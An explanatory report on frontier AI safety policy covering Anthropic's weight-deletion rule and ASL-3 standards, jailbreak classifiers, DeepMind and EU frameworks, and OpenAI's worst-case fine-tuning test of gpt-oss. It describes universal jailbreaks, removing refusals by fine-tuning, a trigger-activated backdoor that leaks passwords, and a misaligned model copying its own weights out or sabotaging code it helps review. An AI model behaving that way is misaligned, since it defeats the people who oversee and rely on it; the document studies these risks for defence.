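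The 5 percent is an assumption made for the example, and other figures give very different results:

| Assumed yearly chance of theft | Over nine months | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 15% | 36% | 67% |

A small chance of theft can justify deletion if the potential harm is great enough. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and that deletion would destroy $500 million of value. With a 4 percent chance of theft, deletion would be worthwhile if the thief had more than about a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. With a 23 percent chance of theft, that threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

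Better storage affects whether deletion is worthwhile much more than the choice of time period does. If an isolated, offline store cut the yearly chance of theft to 0.5 percent, the chance over nine months would fall to about 0.4 percent. Deletion would then be worthwhile only if a thief had roughly a two-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe. Over five years, that threshold would be about one in ten. This supports the order in section 6.2, where Anthropic would try isolation before deletion.

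The nine-month figure is the most doubtful part of the example, because a rival could match the model and still keep terrorists from using it. Stolen weights would help a terrorist until a comparable open-weight model appears or somebody finds a reliable way around a rival's safeguards, which could take much longer than nine months. A state with its own AI industry might get the ability sooner. The case for deletion is stronger the longer it would take the likely thief to get the ability elsewhere.

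The yearly chance of theft probably wouldn't stay constant. Spies have most reason to steal a model while it is among the best in the world, so much of the risk may fall in the first few months. A company that expects to fix its security soon has a good reason to store the model. If it suspects intruders in its systems, it may have to delete the model quickly, though they may already have copied it.

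A model also earns less once rivals have caught up, but researchers may still want to study it, and they can often wait for access to an offline copy. Doubt about the original test is another reason to store the model. If there is only an even chance that it is dangerous, the expected harm from theft is half what it would be if the danger were certain.

One can also object in principle to counting only the first nine months. The nine-month figure measures marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what others already pose. In 2023 Anthropic instead measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company excuses its own risks by pointing to everyone else's. By that standard, a theft in the fourth year counts even if rivals sell an equally dangerous model. In 2026 Anthropic gave marginal risk a much larger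 place in its policy.

### What replaced the deletion rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no rule on deleting weights and no section corresponding to 6.2. The company's announcement of the rewrite doesn't mention deletion. Four revisions followed, and the latest, version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no rule on deleting weights either.

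Anthropic has no published obligation to delete anything, but it can still delete a model if it wants to. In April 2026 it stated explicitly that it remained free to take precautions, such as a pause in development, in cases the policy didn't cover.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises on its own to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of that kind, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Anthropic could therefore store such a model with weaker protection than it recommends, and would have no duty to delete it.

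Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations, whether it meets the matching standards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If a decision to go ahead depends largely on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must approve the report. These requirements replace the old policy's response to inadequate security, which was eventually to remove the weights.

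Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. These promises apply to what it calls highly capable models, which could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures at least match theirs.

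The delays in the new policy would do little about weights that already exist. In version 2.2, Anthropic set conditions for when it could "deploy or store" a model. Under the new policy, a company that falls short must delay its next model or release, while the existing weights stay on its servers.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

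This argument is stronger against pausing than against deletion. A company that stops all its training may no longer be able to compete, while one that deletes a single model and keeps the recipe loses money and time. If Anthropic were the only developer with a dangerous model, theft of its weights could also spread the dangerous ability to others, so deleting them would reduce the risk for everyone, whatever its competitors did. The argument is much stronger once several companies have similar models, because a thief can target the least secure company.

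Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. It had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but wrote that the protections it had sketched for them might be impossible without help from others, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet achievable. It had hoped that governments would act as models reached dangerous levels, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It considered defining the higher levels so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

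The deletion rule would have been much harder to follow at higher safety levels. Anthropic could meet ASL-3, so the rule imposed no burden there. ASL-4 would have required protection against theft by states, which no leading laboratory could offer in 2026. If Anthropic had extended section 6.2 to ASL-4, it might have had to delete its best models as soon as they crossed the threshold, unless an isolated store proved secure enough. Even then, Anthropic could not have run the models for customers as usual.

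Another reason was that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarises the company's case that crossing one would have brought very costly protections or even a pause, and that the resulting reluctance could have misled the public about the danger. A promise to delete weights makes this motive especially strong, because the chief executive, who helped decide whether a model had crossed, would also have had to give up the company's most valuable product.

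Version 2.2 partly guarded against this by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough for weaker protections. In 2025 the company applied ASL-3 without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements, so this decision is weak evidence of what the executives would have done if the alternative had been deletion. Another remedy would be to let an independent body decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement for the industry in the long run, in which outside parties judge whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

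Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought the old policy had worked best when it set ambitious but reachable targets, such as making models harder to jailbreak. He thought Anthropic could not achieve protection against states within about two years unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so much that the effect was similar. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments, he had argued that a developer should not even store a model that it could not protect.

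### The dispute over broken promises

Critics accused Anthropic of going back on its word. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He also pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made those commitments. The wording of the earlier policies supports the critics. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that following its scheme meant committing to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe.

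Karnofsky replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Some critics said that Anthropic employees had encouraged this impression by describing the policy to them as binding.

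In version 1.0 of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, it broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk. Readers who knew only the 2023 policy had good reason to expect a firmer promise than the one Anthropic had made by 2025.

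The argument was mostly about pausing, and the deletion rule got much less attention. There is no sign that Anthropic ever kept a model it was obliged to delete. It withdrew the promise before it had to give anything up to keep it, and did so through a procedure that the policy allowed, which is different from breaking a rule in force. But a promise to delete a valuable model is useful to the public mainly because it still holds when the company would rather keep the model, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation was becoming more likely.

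Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, had mixed views. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments or other companies to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect. They were less worried than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and knew about the exception.

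On closer study, Williams and Freund became more positive. They compared three courses. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, which the company thought would leave it behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down its own contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add other measures, the course they preferred. The same choice applied to deletion, where a rule that the company would suspend when it became expensive might have given the public false comfort.

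They particularly valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had not weakened any existing protection. But they criticised the company for setting its own goals and judging its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. They thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They added that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

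Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worried that some would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They concluded that the overall effect of the rewrite would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how those companies responded.

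## Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and the case for planning security and deployment separately

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and used its ASL-3 protections for the first time, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic planned and tested ASL-3's security and deployment standards separately, and other developers have good reasons to do the same.

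### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

The relevant threshold was CBRN-3 (short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), which covers help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic applied it by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

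Anthropic decided in advance to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, whatever its tests found. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold that the weaker ASL-2 protections were sufficient. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. It wanted to have the stronger protections ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults early.

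Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that a user could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that, based on the company's modelling, this might be possible. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the interview.

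These results did not settle the question, and Anthropic noted that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the weaker protections were enough. At the same time, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller advance, under ASL-2. The precaution was a much smaller burden on Anthropic than holding Opus 4 back until the tests were finished.

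Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. Obsolete objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests, and it left most details of the protections for a later update. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic could still compare Opus 4 with the ASL-4 weapons threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, but outsiders had less to check its conclusion against.

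### The two ASL-3 standards

The two standards start from different attackers and set different goals.

| | Deployment Standard | Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Users who try persistently to get dangerous help, especially people with basic technical training | Criminal hackers, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic |
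| What it protects | The dangerous abilities of the running model | The file of weights |
| Goal | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse | Strong protection against theft by most attackers |
| Main tests | Attempts to jailbreak the model, monitoring of real use, speed of repair | Audits, simulated break-ins, outside review of the list of threats |
| Left out | Single facts that are already easy to find | States that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with access to systems that process weights |

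Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of the Security Standard because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do. States with their own weapons scientists need less help from a model than amateurs do.

The Deployment Standard reflects advice from biosecurity specialists. They told Anthropic that making these weapons takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would mostly need help over many conversations. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one question is therefore of limited use. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past the safeguards. It did not design the new measures to hide publicly available information such as the chemical formula of sarin.

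The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Opus 4's replies and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibited, which were clearly harmless, and which might be legitimate but touched on the same subjects as the prohibited ones. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. They blocked some innocent requests and required a moderate amount of extra computing.

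Slower and more accurate programs check conversations afterwards. They can't stop an answer the user has already received, but they can reveal a jailbreak the first classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. Before the launch, it had researchers attack the classifiers in a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company found fixes for them.

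Some legitimate scientists need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking while it continues to monitor them.

For the Security Standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. It planned for attacks through suppliers, offices, cloud systems and employees' devices, and for intruders who use a limited login to gain wider access or send data out of the company. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Access expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software, and decoy systems help expose intruders.

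Anthropic also set preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, and expected to tighten them over time. Setting these limits had already forced the company to learn how data moved out of its systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

Anthropic can measure its success against misuse more directly than against theft. Under the Deployment Standard, testers had to show that attackers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get consistent help that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within its limits. Users constantly attempt jailbreaks, so the company collects plenty of evidence.

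Attempts to steal weights are harder to count. The Security Standard therefore relied on audits of a sample of controls and on expert teams who simulate attacks. It also included an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent. That figure shows effort but is weak evidence of whether a capable criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

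### The change eight days before the release

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those with standing access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access. The standard still covered employees who had neither.

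Anthropic described this as a minor revision. The safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the new protections but accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. The timing makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove the motive, because Anthropic has not published an assessment of whether it could have met the earlier version.

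In the policy's change log, Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. It added that the employees who might be able to steal the weights were too few to affect the risk significantly.

The second argument is weak because one thief can publish the file, and the number of people who could then use the model doesn't depend on how many employees could have taken it. Anthropic's argument works better if those employees are both few and very unlikely to leak the weights, but the change log contains no evidence about how likely a leak is. The policy also doesn't define "systems that process model weights" or say how many people can access them. It is also unclear how the policy applies to staff at the cloud companies that host the model.

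The change left ASL-3 less demanding than RAND's SL3 in one respect, since SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee who already has access. Anthropic's actual defences may be better than its standard required. For example, the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights would hinder a dishonest engineer. But Anthropic could now release the model without showing that its defences would stop that engineer. Obsolete pointed out that the company also judged its own compliance and risked only damage to its reputation.

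### Why separate plans make sense

Misusing a hosted model takes an account and a good jailbreak, while stealing it requires breaking into the company or recruiting an employee. The amateur described in the CBRN-3 threshold could plausibly misuse the model but probably couldn't steal it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) draws the same distinction. Google DeepMind expects the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons to have low or medium resources, and thinks they are unlikely to be as capable at theft as RAND's OC3 attackers.

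A thief can remove the model's refusals and also escape the classifiers, which run on the company's servers. Anthropic gave this as its reason for protecting the weights, because a stolen copy would allow the long, uninterrupted conversations it feared. Filters and security therefore can't make up for each other's weaknesses.

An example with invented figures shows why a company shouldn't put all its effort into either security or deployment safeguards. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the weights and, independently, a 10 percent chance that someone finds a lasting universal jailbreak. The chance of at least one of these is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the company cuts the chance of a jailbreak to 1 percent but leaves its security alone, the total falls only to about 11 percent. Halving both chances would bring it just below 10 percent. The two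 events are not equally bad, because a company can often block a jailbreak once it finds one but can't get a stolen file back.

Security also has to come first, because a thief can copy a nearly finished version of the model months before any customer uses it. Filters are unnecessary until somebody can send the model a request. Anthropic built this order into its 2025 policy, under which its promised pause in training equally capable or stronger models would end once it met the Security Standard, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard.

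Anthropic planned to start even earlier for models that might automate AI research. It aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. It treated that ability as a checkpoint well short of being able to do a researcher's job.

The AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, is further evidence that the two standards can be separated. A model reached it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Such a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard. Instead, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

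Anthropic's explanation of this rule was not entirely consistent. When it narrowed the Security Standard in May 2025, it wrote that the dangers at AI R&D-4 came from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and generally did not depend on theft. If so, the written case mattered more than the Security Standard. Google DeepMind gives a clearer reason to guard the weights of such models, which is that a thief could use them to develop more powerful ones.

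Security improvements also take much longer than changes to a filter. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a jailbreak within days to weeks of learning about it. It can have a language model write many variations of the attack and then train a classifier to block them. In Anthropic's research, this greatly reduced the success of similar attacks and helped somewhat less against unfamiliar ones.

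By contrast, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, seven months before it put the standard into effect, and many of the measures were already in place by then. They included new access rules, checks on outside software, approved hardware suppliers and a larger security team. RAND later estimated that reaching SL3 would take six to 12 months, and protection against states would take longer. A company that waits for a worrying test result before it starts work on security will probably have to leave a dangerous model poorly guarded for months, or delete it.

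This comparison is a little unfair to security, since the first set of classifiers also took months to build. Anthropic was already developing them in October 2024. But a company can keep adjusting its classifiers once they work, whereas better security may require new buildings, new hardware or a different way of working for every researcher.

If Anthropic had used a single standard for both theft and misuse, it might have had to stop training because a chatbot filter wasn't ready, even if nobody outside the company could use the model. Excellent results on jailbreak tests might also have distracted it from weak protection of the model's weights. With separate standards, the company has to meet each one in its own right.

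### How Google DeepMind and the EU draw the line

In version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind plans security mitigations and deployment mitigations differently. For security, it recommends a level based on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability. For deployment, staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk, and an internal body must accept that estimate before outsiders can use the model. At the higher thresholds, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

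Google DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models that could help cause severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders, such as background checks and simulations of attacks by advanced hacking groups. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it recommends no more than Level 2+ because defenders could also use AI and adapt, and because stronger security would slow innovation.

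Google DeepMind raises its recommendation to SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and to SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. Someone who stole the second kind of model and had enough computing power might quickly develop something far more dangerous. Google DeepMind argues that the whole industry must adopt SL4 at that point, or its recommendations will do little good.

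Google DeepMind also requires the two kinds of protection at different times. Once a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, deployment mitigations are necessary only for external deployment. The company can continue to develop the model and use it internally without them, but it must still judge the security of the weights to be adequate. Anthropic's 2025 rule on training is similar.

Both parts leave the company a lot of discretion. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if other developers apply the same level to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. When it judges whether a release is safe enough, it can consider that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed Level 2+ as an improvement, but criticised the framework for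 its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

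The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about five to 15 companies. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering requests, training a model to refuse and opening access in stages. Commitment 6 covers security, and under it each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company must also keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights and limit who can reach them, or use other measures that achieve the same results.

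Under Commitment 6, a company must protect a model's weights until they are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". A company that switches off a dangerous model but keeps its weights must therefore continue to protect them. The register of copies should make secure deletion easier.

Publishing the weights also ends the duty, since nothing is left to steal. But a company can't publish a dangerous model just to save money on security. Commitment 4 allows it to release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Commitment 5, which still applies after publication, requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company distributes the model, including against users who try to train them away. That is very hard to achieve with published weights.

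The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. A model that needs strict protection today could become exempt as open-weight models improve. The exemption makes sense if the best open-weight model is at least as dangerous. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, and the exemption doesn't mention that case.

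| | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When security is due | Before training an equally capable or stronger model | Before further development or any deployment | Throughout the model's life |
| When protection against misuse is due | Before deployment | Before external deployment | Throughout the model's life, in a form that suits its release |
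| Attackers to keep from the weights | Most attackers other than states | Depends on the ability, from Level 2+ to SL4 | Chosen by the company, within limits |
| When security may end or weaken | No end while Anthropic keeps the model | If similar models have weaker security, or open release is worth the risk | When the weights are public or securely deleted, or an open-weight model is more capable |
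| Harm by the model itself | A separate written case at the AI research threshold | Both kinds of protection, including for high-risk internal use | Both kinds of protection, with models treated as possible insiders |

The Code differs from the two companies' policies mainly on timing. Its safety and security commitments both apply throughout the model's life, including development, although a company may strengthen security in stages as the model becomes more capable. The Code therefore supports separate plans, but not the idea that protection against misuse can always wait until release.

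### Insiders, internal use and misaligned models

An employee with access to the weights could steal the model or misuse it. After May 2025, Anthropic's Security Standard no longer covered theft by such an employee. The company's deployment rules covered staff, but the demanding jailbreak tests applied only to systems open to general users. For internal use, Anthropic relied on access controls and monitoring.

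Those are largely the same kinds of defence that protect the weights. If one administrator can approve access and alter the logs, that person could defeat both plans at once, and the two risks would not be independent, contrary to what the calculation above assumed. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now against insiders who might misuse its models. That may be right, but it makes protection against internal misuse depend on how well the security team does its job.

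Some products also make theft and misuse hard to tell apart. Letting customers fine-tune a model is a deployment decision, but a customer could use the service to remove the model's refusals, much as someone who stole the weights would. Anthropic warned that its jailbreak tests might be impossible to pass if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation. Distillation is also hard to classify, because a paying customer copies the model's abilities without breaking into any systems.

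Google DeepMind's misuse rules require no deployment mitigations for internal use. But the company does review high-risk internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research or evade basic oversight. It may limit what the model can do, monitor its written reasoning, or refuse to proceed until the remaining risk is acceptable.

A misaligned model is the hardest case to assign to either the security plan or the deployment plan. It already has permission to work on the company's computers, so it resembles an employee more than an outside intruder. Copying its own weights to an outside machine would be a security failure. But if it secretly inserted flaws into the company's code, no weights would leave the company's control and no user would have misused the model.

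The EU Code requires companies to treat models as possible insider threats. The Future of Life Institute's text lists sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out. It also calls for checks on whether anyone has tampered with the training data. The Code separately suggests, among its safety mitigations, defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards. The same behaviour therefore belongs in both the security and deployment plans, and a company has to make sure neither team leaves it to the other.

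Security and deployment are closely connected in Anthropic's own security work. As part of its ASL-3 measures, Anthropic reviewed changes to code that handles model weights and security systems more strictly. Claude helped with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files, so that the extra checks would not slow engineers down. This probably catches mistakes that busy people would miss. But if the model were misaligned, it would be helping to check the defences meant to contain it, and neither a jailbreak test nor a search for outside intruders would be likely to reveal the problem.

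Anthropic has started to assess this risk in separate reports. In a pilot report finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) examined the chance that misaligned actions by Opus 4 could lead to a catastrophe, and METR reviewed the work. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was below its AI research threshold, so its policy did not yet depend on the report. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to confidently rule out that newer models had reached that threshold. It had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 that month.

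## GPT-2 and gpt-oss: deciding whether to publish weights

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as deleting them, so it should require stronger evidence than waiting, although waiting also has drawbacks. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI switched to a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions until it released the full model in November. By then the harms OpenAI had feared had not appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere.

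Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had been very useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI could at least use the delay to watch what people did with the smaller versions.

Few developers followed the precedent at first. Most tested their models, added safeguards and then released them. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could enforce its safeguards, while Meta published the weights of its Llama models.

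### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to run more safety tests (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). In August it released the model in two sizes and published a study of the larger one.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but that figure means little once users can retrain the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The team had OpenAI's best training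 methods, which few attackers could match.

The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer, and rewarded gpt-oss for complying. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

The team then tried to raise the model's skill in biology and hacking. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's policy, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the policy's threshold for it. For biology, the team trained the model to search the web and to answer questions about laboratory work. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

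Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Task | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
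|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in procedures that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

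SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing.

To improve gpt-oss's hacking, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time or giving up too early on a promising approach.

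Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. They judged its marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI considered their results when it decided to publish the weights.

### How much the test could show

The evidence on hacking was fairly strong, since gpt-oss was far from able to carry out an attack alone. The safety margin in biology was thinner. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, described o3 as close to the High threshold. On an earlier set of four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on all but ProtocolQA. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A model that nearly matched o3 may therefore have been close to the level at which OpenAI would require safeguards, and nobody can enforce those safeguards once the weights are published.

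Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to "High", because OpenAI has not published clear criteria for that level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. METR's main remaining concern was the unpublished criteria.

METR's review was also narrow. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

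The team didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models to be harmful, so the study probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Other weaknesses had the opposite effect. The training data were limited, the model had only simple tools, and the team didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

These gaps are more serious because the release is permanent. The team measured what an attacker could do with 2025 methods, but people can apply newer methods to the weights for as long as copies exist. The study also excluded better-funded groups, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the more capable version.

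### What happened after release

Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release, according to Özcan and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues had expected this, which is why they tested a version without refusals. Whether OpenAI misjudged the risk depends on whether anyone has used one of these versions to do serious harm that they could not otherwise have done, rather than on how many versions exist.

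Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's. This supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss added little, since the public would soon have had equivalent models anyway. It also means that OpenAI's careful testing did little to control which models became available.

### Why both kinds of protection fail

Security mitigations can't protect published weights from theft, because anyone may download the file. The remaining security problem is authenticity, since somebody can alter a model and republish it for others to install. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model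 encountered a trigger, it leaked a project's passwords and keys. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published. This protects users from tampered copies but doesn't stop people from misusing the genuine model.

Most deployment mitigations fail for open-weight models because they run on the developer's servers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters for its own customers, but an attacker can run a separate copy without them.

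Refusal training remains in the weights after they are published, but users can remove it. They may also weaken it by accident. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that compressing a model or merging it with another can damage its safeguards while leaving its performance intact.

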